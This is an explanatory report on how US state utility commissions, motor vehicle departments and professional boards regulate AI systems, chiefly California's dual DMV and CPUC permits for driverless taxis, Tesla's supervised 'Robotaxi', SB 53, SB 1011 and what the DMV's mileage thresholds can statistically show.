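# Regulating AI through existing utility and licensing bodies

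## What utility commissions, motor vehicle departments and professional boards do

State agencies in the United States decide who may sell electricity, drive a car or practise medicine, and some of them have begun to make the same kind of decision about AI systems. The clearest case is the driverless taxi in California. A company that wants to run one needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers for hire. Regulating AI through existing bodies means relying on agencies like these, with their current powers and staff or some additions, instead of creating a new AI regulator.

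A public utilities commission licenses and supervises companies that provide services such as electricity, gas and passenger transport. A motor vehicle department licenses drivers and registers vehicles. A professional board, often made up mostly of practitioners, licenses and disciplines members of a profession such as medicine or law. The three differ in who runs them, who pays for them and who can overrule them.

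### Public utilities commissions

A utilities commission decides how much an electricity company may collect from its customers, who usually cannot switch because only one company runs wires to their homes. In September 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission made this decision for Southern California Edison. It allowed the company $4.39 billion less for 2025 to 2028 than the company had requested, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report*.

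The CPUC began in 1911 as a railroad commission. Its authority has since grown to cover private telephone, energy and water companies, household movers and passenger transport, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's analysis of *AB 13* (2025). Its transport role matters most for AI, because that role brought driverless taxis under the commission. The commission licenses carriers including limousines, airport shuttles, charter buses and ride-hailing companies, and enforces safety standards and insurance requirements for them, according to the California State Budget's *Public Utilities Commission* chapter.

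Five full-time commissioners run the agency. The Governor appoints them to staggered six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. They may hold no financial interest in anything the commission regulates, and a utility executive must wait two years after leaving the industry before joining. The Governor cannot dismiss a commissioner. The *California Constitution*, as Justia reproduces it, gives that power to the Legislature, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and a finding of incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. In practice, commissioners are less independent of the Governor than these rules suggest. The Assembly committee found that eleven of the twelve commissioners appointed between 2012 and 2025 came straight from jobs in the executive branch.

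The Platte Institute's *Research Note* counts 30 commissions with three members, 19 with five and 4 with seven. In 38 of them, the governor appoints the members subject to the legislature's approval. Voters elect commissioners in many of the remaining states, according to *Serving the Public Interest*, a guide from NARUC, the commissions' national association. North Carolina's commission is an agency of the General Assembly, the state's legislature, according to its *About the NC Utilities Commission*. Appeals of commission decisions generally go to the courts. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *About the Commission* states that the state Supreme Court hears them there.

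Regulated companies pay for most of their own regulation. California's utilities pay annual fees, which under Public.Law's *Cal. Pub. Util. Code Section 431* must together match the authorised budget of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), after allowing for other sources. In 2025–26 the CPUC received nothing from the General Fund, which holds ordinary state taxes. Its total budget of about $1.97 billion is large for a regulator because roughly three quarters goes to telephone and broadband programmes and to others funded by a gas surcharge. Of its 1,751 positions, 193 deal with transport, including those of railway track inspectors.

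In a contested case, a utility commission acts much like a court. It weighs all the parties' interests, and commissioners may not discuss the case outside the hearing room. The commission is not the customers' lawyer, a common misunderstanding that NARUC's guide addresses directly. California therefore has a separate Public Advocate's Office to argue for customers before the CPUC.

### Motor vehicle departments

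California's DMV serves more than 31 million holders of driver's licences and identity cards and registers more than 36 million vehicles, according to the *Transportation* chapter of the California State Budget for 2026–27. It also licenses businesses that sell and service vehicles. Much of this work is routine and high-volume, unlike a utility rate case.

A single director, not a commission, heads the California DMV, and the governor appoints the director and may dismiss them at will, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Steve Gordon, who came from the technology company Cisco and the medical supplier Becton Dickinson, took the post in July 2019, according to the California DMV's *Meet Our Leadership Team*. The department belongs to the state's Transportation Agency, alongside the highway patrol. A governor who wants a different policy on driverless cars can in principle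 get it from the DMV very quickly, but may have to wait for commissioners' terms to expire to get it from the CPUC.

The DMV collects about $15.5 billion a year for the state, most of which other bodies spend. Its own money comes mostly from the Motor Vehicle Account, which is funded mainly by vehicle registration and driver's licence fees. Techwire's *Analyst Finds DMV Budget Request Largely Reasonable* reported that in 2021 the Legislature's budget analysts put the account's share of DMV spending at around 95 percent. Drivers pay for the DMV much as utilities pay for the CPUC, but no single driver contributes a significant share of its budget.

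### Professional boards

A patient who thinks a surgeon was negligent can complain to the state medical board. In California, a central unit sorts the complaints and passes the serious ones to investigators. If the evidence supports the complaint, the Attorney General's office prosecutes the case. The board may then put the doctor on probation, and inspectors meet the doctor in person to check compliance. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions, and Economic Development's *Background Paper for The Medical Board of California* (2023) describes this process and reports that enforcement accounts for three quarters of the board's spending.

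The Medical Board of California has fifteen seats, eight for physicians and seven for members of the public. The Governor fills thirteen, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee choose one public member each, according to the board's *Board Members and Executive Staff*. In June 2026 the public members included the managing partner of a law firm and the owner of a life-coaching company. Members meet about four times a year for $100 a day, so the daily work falls to staff. In 2024-2025 that work included 6,647 new physician licences and 73,605 renewals, according to Hooper Lundy's *Highlights from the Medical Board of California 2024-2025 Annual Report*.

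Fees fund everything the board does. More than 80 percent of its revenue came from physicians' license renewals, which cost $863 every two years in 2023. The Legislature sets the fees. It had set them lower than the board requested, and by 2022–23 the board was relying on loans to keep operating, including $10 million from the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair.

The Legislature controls a board's existence as well as its money. A board expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, and they hold hearings before doing so, a procedure called sunset review. In 2021 they extended the Medical Board for only two years and ordered an independent monitor to examine how it handled complaints. Lawmakers rarely have such a direct threat to use against a regulator. For AI, the important limit on a professional board is that it licenses people, so it cannot suspend a licence for software.

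### Delegated authority, rules, orders and permits

These agencies have only the powers that a legislature, or in the CPUC's case also the state constitution, has given them, which lawyers call delegated authority. Legislatures delegate mainly because agencies have technical expertise and can work out details that a statute leaves open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Legislatures can later amend the statute or take the power back, and a federal court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the authority Congress gave. Delegation itself is also limited. The US Supreme Court repeated in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that legislative power belongs to the legislature alone, but according to the National Constitution Center it has allowed a great deal of delegation where Congress supplies principles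 to guide the agency. State courts apply their own versions of this limit.

An agency uses its delegated authority mainly through rulemaking and adjudication. Rulemaking produces a general rule for everyone in a class, such as a requirement that all passenger carriers hold insurance. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and then issues the final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. In adjudication, the agency decides a particular case and issues an order that binds the parties. Both take place in a proceeding, a formal, recorded process in which the agency takes evidence and comments before it issues a rule or decision.

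The usual definition of adjudication comes from the federal *Administrative Procedure Act*, which includes decisions on licences because it treats them as orders. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) uses the term more narrowly. Its "adjudicatory" proceedings investigate violations and have a deadline of twelve months. Proceedings that set rates or general policy have eighteen months, which the commission can extend.

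A permit is official permission to carry on an activity, usually with conditions. A licence is the same thing, and the federal definition also includes certificates, approvals and registrations. Under federal law, licensing includes renewing, limiting, modifying, suspending and revoking a licence as well as granting or denying it, so an agency that grants a permit keeps authority over the activity afterwards.

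Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss use a stricter definition, under which regulation must shift away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). By this definition, an agency that is merely slow, underfunded or mistaken is not captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers diagnose capture far more often than they prove it. The definition still depends on a "public interest" that people dispute, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes the legislature has passed.

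Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers make. A report from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls them "the largest and most powerful" systems. A statute needs a more precise definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), California's law covers models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train. This threshold measures size, which is only a rough guide to capability.

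### A permit compared with a law enforced afterwards

Suppose a driver's eyesight is failing. Under ordinary traffic law, the police can ticket the driver for running a red light, and a pedestrian can sue after a collision, but both must wait for something to go wrong and then prove it. Licensing allows the state to act earlier. Drivers must pass tests before they may drive, and if the DMV later learns that a driver has become unsafe, it can suspend the licence before anyone is hurt. The California State Budget's *Department of Motor Vehicles* chapter describes a programme for monitoring unsafe drivers and suspending or revoking their right to drive.

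In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces the same idea back to English pubs. In 1552 Parliament began requiring alehouses to hold licences, to control the disorder in them. In Wheeler's view, a licence first bars anyone without one from an activity, then places duties on whoever holds it. Most law that applies to AI doesn't require permission first. For example, a company that uses a chatbot to defraud its customers breaks the law against fraud, but it didn't need approval to launch the chatbot.

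### Three ways to assign the job

People who say that existing regulators can handle AI may mean that these agencies can do so under current law, or that they could if legislators passed a new one.

Regulating AI through existing bodies may mean that those bodies apply the powers they already have. The California Public Utilities Commission already licenses companies that carry passengers for pay, so it can require a driverless taxi company to get a permit under the existing statute. Bodies that don't issue permits can also apply existing law to AI. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." This approach requires no new legislation, but a body can do only what the existing law allows.

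Or they may mean that the legislature should give an existing body a new AI mandate. California did this in 2025 with SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, which gave new duties to two existing offices. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency (California Legislature, analysis of *SB 53*, 2025). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those who break the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

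Creating a new AI agency is a different proposal, and it needs a statute, a budget and a staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Wheeler also wants a new federal agency, but one that sets and enforces standards for every AI provider and issues no licences. Choosing the regulator does not settle whether anyone will need a permit. SB 53, for example, gave existing offices new duties without creating a permit.

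The distinction between giving an existing agency a new mandate and creating a new agency is also not always clear. California's Public Advocate's Office is part of the CPUC, but the Governor appoints its director and the law reserves an account for its use alone. A legislature could set up an AI office within an existing commission on similar terms.

The choice became a practical one over about three years. Altman made his request to the Senate in May 2023. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts instead, which published its final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill built on that report. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and made California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly.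 Over the same period the state's two permit agencies were dealing with driverless cars, and the CPUC counted autonomous vehicles as part of its ordinary work in its report for 2025.

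## Checking whether an existing body has authority over an AI system

An agency has authority over an AI system only where the system does something the agency may already regulate. The check therefore starts by identifying the regulated activity the system performs, rather than the technology it uses. The next steps are to find the statute that covers the activity, determine who must hold the permit, and look for versions of the activity that the statute excludes. In California, the exclusions have caused the most argument.

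### A driverless taxi in California

In California, a driverless taxi needs two permissions under separate statutes, one to drive on public roads and one to carry passengers for hire.

The DMV's authority over the driving comes from section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which the Legislature wrote for autonomous vehicles. The CPUC summarises that section in its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision on driverless passenger service. Under the section, a manufacturer must apply to the DMV before running an autonomous vehicle on a public road, and the DMV must adopt the rules it considers necessary for safe operation.

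The CPUC has no statute for driverless cars equivalent to the DMV's new mandate, so it relies on older powers in the Public Utilities Code. Section 5360 defines a "charter-party carrier" as "every person engaged in the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation", with some exclusions. This definition covers limousine firms, and because it doesn't require a human driver, it also covers companies selling driverless rides. Section 5381 allows the CPUC to supervise every such carrier and to do whatever is "necessary and convenient" for that purpose.

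San Francisco went to court over the permit the CPUC gave Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and lost in 2025. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court found that Waymo had met the requirements the commission set in an earlier decision.

The DMV issues its permit to the vehicle's manufacturer, and the CPUC issues its permit to the carrier. This has caused little difficulty so far because one company has filled both roles, but that may change. In the proposed text of its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, for the proceeding that opened in August 2025, the CPUC noted that ride-hailing companies planned to use driverless cars belonging to others, and that private owners might one day offer their own cars for hire. The commission had no rules for either arrangement, and it asked who should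 report the data and whether privately owned cars needed their own permit category.

### How the two permits depend on each other

A company cannot get the CPUC's driverless permit without the matching permit from the DMV. If the DMV suspends or revokes that permit, the CPUC's authorisation stops automatically. This happened to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, in October 2023, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists all three Cruise permits as suspended.

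A company with a DMV permit also needs permission from the CPUC only if it offers rides. The CPUC requires a pilot permit even if the rides are free. Of the three manufacturers that had DMV permission for commercial deployment in 2025, only Waymo needed the CPUC's permission as well, because it ran taxis. Nuro delivered goods, and Mercedes-Benz sold a limited automated system to private buyers.

The rules for restarting a suspended service are less clear. In 2018 the CPUC ruled that it must decide for itself whether a company could safely resume once the DMV had restored its permit. In its 2020 decision on commercial service, it said only that the company must wait for the DMV. The proposed 2026 decision would let CPUC staff restore the authorisation after the company documents that it has fixed the problem, or refer difficult cases to the commissioners.

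A company also needs two approvals to expand. The DMV approves an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which an automated vehicle may drive. A taxi company that enlarges its domain must then ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan. In January 2024 the DMV approved Waymo for parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, and CPUC staff gave their approval about seven weeks later. A much larger expansion, covering the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, took longer. The DMV approved it in 2025, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026, added to its application in May and received approval on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

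If two agencies split oversight, a problem can end up with neither. When Waymo sought the 2024 expansion, the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance objected that the company's safety plan did not deal adequately with police and fire crews. The CPUC's draft *Resolution Affirming the Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division's Disposition* (2024) replies that the commission's rules did not require a carrier to cover the subject, and that the DMV, as the lead agency on vehicle safety, might be the better place to raise it. The reply is legally sound, because the CPUC's plan is about passengers, and a fire crew whose path a taxi blocks is not a passenger. But an objector has to know which agency is responsible for which part of a single incident.

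Local governments have little formal power over any of this. Los Angeles's transport department and San Mateo County both protested the 2024 expansion, but CPUC staff found that their protests lacked valid grounds. Airports have more power because a carrier needs written consent from each airport it serves, which is effectively a further permit.

### Limousine rules for a car with no driver's seat

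An agency that uses an old category also takes on its rules. Charter-party carriers must follow General Order 157-E, which the CPUC wrote with human drivers in mind and which includes a 19-point vehicle inspection. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, builds a car without windshield wipers, a rear-view mirror, a front seat adjustment or a speedometer, so it had to ask for exemptions from those inspection items. Other carriers needed exemptions because a parent company owned their vehicles, or because the vehicles had manufacturer's plates instead of commercial registration.

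No one contested these requests, but the rules for commercial service still required an order of the full commission for each one. The proposed 2026 decision would make the equipment exemptions unnecessary and let staff handle the other routine ones. Such mismatches take up time and create paperwork, but the commission can fix them in its own proceeding. A gap in the definition of the regulated activity is harder to fix.

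### Tesla's service with a human driver

Tesla sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi". A person sits in the driver's seat and supervises software that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The company has had a charter-party permit since March 2025. It has no CPUC permit for autonomous vehicles, and under current rules it doesn't need one.

Whether California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles cover a car depends on how the state defines autonomy. SAE International ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human in the conditions it is designed for. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code excludes systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of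 a human operator", and the DMV treats only Level 3 and above as autonomous. Tesla classes its system as Level 2. The California Public Utilities Commission's programme is open only to holders of the relevant DMV permit, so a Level 2 car falls outside both agencies' autonomous-vehicle rules.

In March 2026, Pat Tsen, the CPUC official responsible for transport enforcement, told a podcast host who had paid for a ride that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," as EVXL reports in *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* quotes the rest of the explanation. The commission considers the person behind the wheel the driver, as in a limousine, and Tesla does not have to file the trip reports required of Waymo and Zoox.

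According to the DMV's statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, Tesla has held a permit since 2014 to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, but it cannot collect fares under it. That statement is better evidence than Tsen's understanding that Tesla had no DMV permit.

This was apparently still the arrangement at the end of 2026. Tesla is missing from the CPUC's list of permits, though the list is not fully up to date. A Chinese travel guide of 6 December, 驾驶美学's *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (2026), also reports that Tesla was not on the list and that its cars serving San José's airport had human drivers. An AI system wrote the guide from public information, so it is weak evidence on its own. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, includes California among the states where Tesla had launched driverless rides, which conflicts with everything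 the CPUC has published.

In a filing to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) argued that driver assistance should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programme because state law does not class such cars as autonomous. It accepted that the CPUC might separately require driver training and advance notice to passengers. It opposed requiring drivers to get each passenger's consent, since at Level 2 the driver decides when to switch the system on. It also opposed Waymo's proposal to ban words such as "robotaxi". Tesla argued that such a ban would exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles, and that other laws already cover misleading advertising, including a rule that the DMV enforces and has used against Tesla.

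There are reasonable arguments for treating a supervised car as a driven car. Many private cars now have similar systems, and the CPUC has never barred ride-hailing drivers from using them. A legally responsible driver is also a real safeguard if that driver pays attention. The argument against is that the public gets no separate data on how well supervision works in a taxi service, where one company employs the drivers, writes the software and has a reason to make the driver's job as small as possible.

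The CPUC, however, has authority over Tesla, because Tesla is a charter-party carrier and section 5381 applies to it in full. The gap exists because the commission chose to tie its special rules for automated cars to the DMV's permit. The commission can change that by rulemaking, while the DMV is bound by the statutory definition until the Legislature amends it. The commission took a step toward this in August 2025 by asking whether carriers using Level 2 systems should face rules on training, insurance and passenger consent. The proposed decision of September 2026 dealt with other questions and left the proceeding open.

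### Uber in California and Arizona

Uber had relied on the same definition in 2016, with a different result. On 14 December that year, it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel, and refused to apply for the DMV's test permit. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the statute because they needed constant human monitoring. The DMV answered that the equipment made the cars autonomous, and that the test permit was meant for cars with a safety driver on board.

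The DMV did not have to wait for a court to settle the argument, because a car needs registration whether or not it is autonomous. Within a week, the department revoked the registrations of Uber's sixteen cars. Uber sent them by truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Ducey had encouraged testing by executive order in 2015, and Arizona required no special permit for a test car with a person at the wheel.

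On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in November 2019 that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and to include a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators.

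A California permit might not have prevented the death. Uber obtained one in March 2017 and tested in both states after that, and the permit allowed the same arrangement of one employee supervising one car. The episode is better evidence of how easily a company can leave a state whose rules it dislikes, at least while its fleet is small enough to move by truck. A taxi business that depends on passengers in San Francisco would find it much harder to leave.

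Uber's and Tesla's cars looked alike to an onlooker, with software steering and a paid employee watching in each. California treated them differently because Uber was testing technology that it intended to run without a driver, while Tesla presents its product as driver assistance. SAE's levels depend on the manufacturer's design intent, so a company's own description of its system strongly affects whether the company needs a permit. An agency that relies on such a definition needs some way to check the description against how the system performs.

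### Other states' legal bases

Pennsylvania's utility commission applied the carrier definition to Uber before driverless taxis existed. Uber had started offering rides there in 2014 without the commission's approval, saying that it was a technology company and not a transport company. In April 2016 the commission fined it about $11.4 million, mostly for nearly 123,000 unauthorised trips. The commission based its decision on what Uber did, which was to arrange paid rides, and gave no weight to how Uber described itself. That reasoning would cover an app that sends out driverless cars. A 2022 law gave the job of certifying the cars themselves to the state's transportation department, which divided authority much as in California.

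Colorado also has two layers of regulation, but the one for road safety is weaker. Its Public Utilities Commission licenses taxis, limousines and ride-hailing companies, so it can regulate driverless taxis that charge fares. A 2017 law lets an automated system drive without special permission if it can obey every state and federal law that applies to it. Otherwise, the company needs approval from the transportation department and the state patrol. This leaves more of the oversight to the utilities commission, whose statutes were not written for evaluating driving software.

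Until recently, Texas required almost no state permission to operate driverless cars. Its 2017 law allowed them if they had insurance, registration and recording equipment and could obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding rules. Senate Bill 2807, which the governor signed in June 2025, requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas DMV before running driverless vehicles commercially. The company largely certifies its own compliance, but the department can now suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

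Nevada created a legal category for "Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies" and had its Transportation Authority, which already supervised carriers, license them. In August 2026 the Authority approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in the county that includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) reports that Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in its first twelve months, and the others up to 1,000 each. California licenses Tesla as a chauffeur service, but Tesla has a driverless permit in Nevada because it applied for one there.

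New York has the same gap as California. Tesla's cars appeared in New York City in 2026 with drivers supervising them, and the city's transportation department told Khalifeh that the cars needed no permit because Tesla was not testing an autonomous system. Testing one requires approval from both the city and the state.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, and the states have regulated drivers. Driving software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job, so both can claim authority over it. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a state cannot set a standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, which has allowed states to require permits.

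Congress has tried to limit states' power to regulate AI systems. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but left them in charge of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law. A companion bill stalled in the Senate in 2018. In May 2025 the House passed a much broader measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

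An override modeled on the 2017 bill would probably reduce the DMV's authority more than the CPUC's. The DMV decides whether a car is safe enough for public roads, which comes close to regulating its performance. The CPUC licenses passenger carriers and requires insurance and a plan for helping stranded riders, an older and more local kind of regulation that the bill largely left alone. The CPUC would still lose some authority, because its driverless permits depend on the DMV's judgement of the car.

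Federal regulators have recently loosened vehicle standards but have not replaced state permits. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration allowed Zoox to charge for rides in up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years. Zoox still had to get state and local approval before collecting fares (Funk 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

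### SB 1011 and AI inside a regulated company

A utility commission can also regulate AI through the companies that use it. The CPUC already regulates how electricity companies operate, including any that let software decide when to cut power to a line. Section 451 of the Public Utilities Code requires utilities to provide safe and reasonable service, and under section 761 the commission must set new rules when it finds a utility's practices or equipment unsafe. These powers apply whether an engineer or a model makes the decision, but few standards yet deal with AI specifically.

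Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026 to fill that gap. The original bill would have required a human to approve every output of a "high-risk automated decision system" at an electricity or gas utility. Licensed engineers would have had to approve engineering decisions, and each system would have had to run in a trial mode for 18 months first. Several unions sponsored the bill out of concern for jobs as well as safety. It would also have required 180 days' notice to workers before a system changed their duties.

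The drafting of California's *SB 1011* (2026) went wrong at the first step of the check, naming the activity. The staff analysis for the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' hearing found that the bill's definition covered equipment that utilities had used for years. For example, automatic reclosers cut power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears, and automatic valves shut off gas after an earthquake. Requiring a person to approve each action could have made the grid more dangerous. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a de facto ban for its members.

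The committee's analysts proposed a narrower version. The CPUC would adopt standards for utilities' use of AI models, using the definition already in state law. Electricity companies would file plans disclosing which models they used and how, and the commission could prohibit a model that would harm safe, reliable or affordable service. The power to prohibit a model would be close to a revocable permit for a particular piece of software.

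Publicly owned utilities posed a separate problem, because the CPUC does not oversee their safety. The original bill assigned that oversight to the California Energy Commission, which did not oversee their safety either. The analysts suggested that the utilities' own boards adopt plans consistent with the CPUC's standards.

The bill passed three committees with amendments, by votes of 13 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2. On 28 May 2026 the Senate moved it to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, at McNerney's own request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The CPUC keeps its general power over utility safety and could write AI standards in its own proceeding. Those standards would bind the utility as the regulated company, and would affect a developer that sold it the model only through their contract.

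## Writing the permit and its entry tests

An agency with authority over an AI system must decide what a company has to show before it starts operating and what it has to keep doing afterwards. The California DMV revised these requirements for driverless vehicles in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The new rules allow heavy trucks, which the state had barred, and require every applicant to argue in writing that its system is safe. The CPUC's separate requirements for driverless taxis have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

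The rules still treat only Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, but they make it easier to question a manufacturer's label, such as Tesla's. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department no longer has to accept that label. It may use "any relevant information" to decide a vehicle's level, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press reports.

### From a safety driver to paid service

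A company must first test its vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use, and decide for itself that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. It can then apply to test on public roads with a trained employee or contractor in the driver's seat. The driver must have held a licence for three years, with no at-fault injury crash in that time and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

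The next permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. To apply for it, the maker of a light vehicle must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, throughout the operational design domain it requests. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before deployment, which includes selling rides. A Level 3 car always needs a person in the seat, so its maker skips the driverless stage and needs 50,000 miles in total. Until deployment, the company may carry members of the public but not charge them.

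Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more need 500,000 miles at each stage, for a total of a million before commercial service. Up to 400,000 of the miles required before driverless testing may come from other states if the company submits the same reports that California requires for its own roads. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage.

The mileage is a condition for applying. Before granting a permit, the DMV also looks at the past year's crash reports, hard braking and system failures. The rules don't set a number of crashes at which an application fails.

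### What 50,000 miles can show

If a system crashes at a steady average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it covers *N* miles without crashing is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. After *N* miles without a crash, an examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*N*. At that confidence level, fifty thousand miles without a crash rule out only rates above about 60 crashes per million miles.

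*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, uses American figures for 2013 as a benchmark for human drivers. That year there were 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.9 per million, and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table applies the 3/*N* rule to the DMV's thresholds.

| Crash-free miles | Where the DMV uses the figure | Crash rates ruled out, per million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
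|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low-speed vehicle, each stage | Above 300 | 158 |
| 25,000 | Light vehicle, enlarging its domain | Above 120 | 63 |
| 50,000 | Light vehicle, each stage | Above 60 | 32 |
| 250,000 | Heavy truck, enlarging its domain | Above 12 | 6 |
| 500,000 | Heavy truck, each stage | Above 6 | 3 |

A system ten times as likely to crash as the average human driver would still have about a 39 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The average human would have a 91 percent chance, so a clean record at this distance does little to distinguish the two. The half-million-mile threshold for trucks is much better at screening out unsafe systems, because a truck that crashed five times as often as the average driver would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching it without a crash.

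The human benchmark of 1.9 is rough, and too low for a place like San Francisco. Drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, and the national average mixes motorways with city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. Even if the real rate there were five times higher, 50,000 miles without a crash would not be enough to show that a car matched it.

Real tests are also less informative than the formula assumes. A single crash in 50,000 miles raises the upper bound from 60 crashes per million miles to about 95. In the first stage, the safety driver prevents some crashes, so the record describes the car and the driver together. The formula also assumes one system with one crash rate, but companies keep changing their software and the mile count does not restart with each new version, so some of the miles may have been driven by software no longer in use.

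Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its vehicles crash no more often than people do. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into use, and that developers and regulators would need other kinds of evidence. No plausible threshold would change this, because only a fleet already in service drives hundreds of millions of miles.

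A 50,000-mile minimum still screens out systems that are plainly not ready and makes a company drive the streets it wants to serve. It also produces records of events much more frequent than crashes. If a car brakes hard once every thousand miles, 50,000 miles yield about 50 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30 percent. The company has to use other evidence to argue that hard braking predicts serious crashes.

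In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which replies to comments, the California DMV attributes its figures to experience in California and to industry data, and describes them as ensuring a sufficient evidence base. It has not defended them on statistical grounds, and they are better understood as minimum experience requirements than as proof of safety.

### The safety case

Because the miles driven cannot show that the system is safe, the manufacturer has to argue this in its safety case. The regulation defines a safety case as the manufacturer's "structured argument", backed by evidence, that its engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Some developers of general-purpose AI models now write similar documents.

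An applicant must describe its evidence in five areas. Functional safety covers what happens when a part, such as a sensor, fails. Safety of the intended function covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. AI safety covers risks specific to machine learning. The other two areas are cybersecurity and operational safety.

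The case must also cover fourteen "core safety information elements", which the DMV took from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. They include the expected fleet size, likely hazards, and how the company tests for known and unknown dangerous situations, maintains the cars, investigates incidents and helps people after a crash. Four apply only once the safety driver is gone: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers. A company may leave an element out if it explains why the element does not apply.

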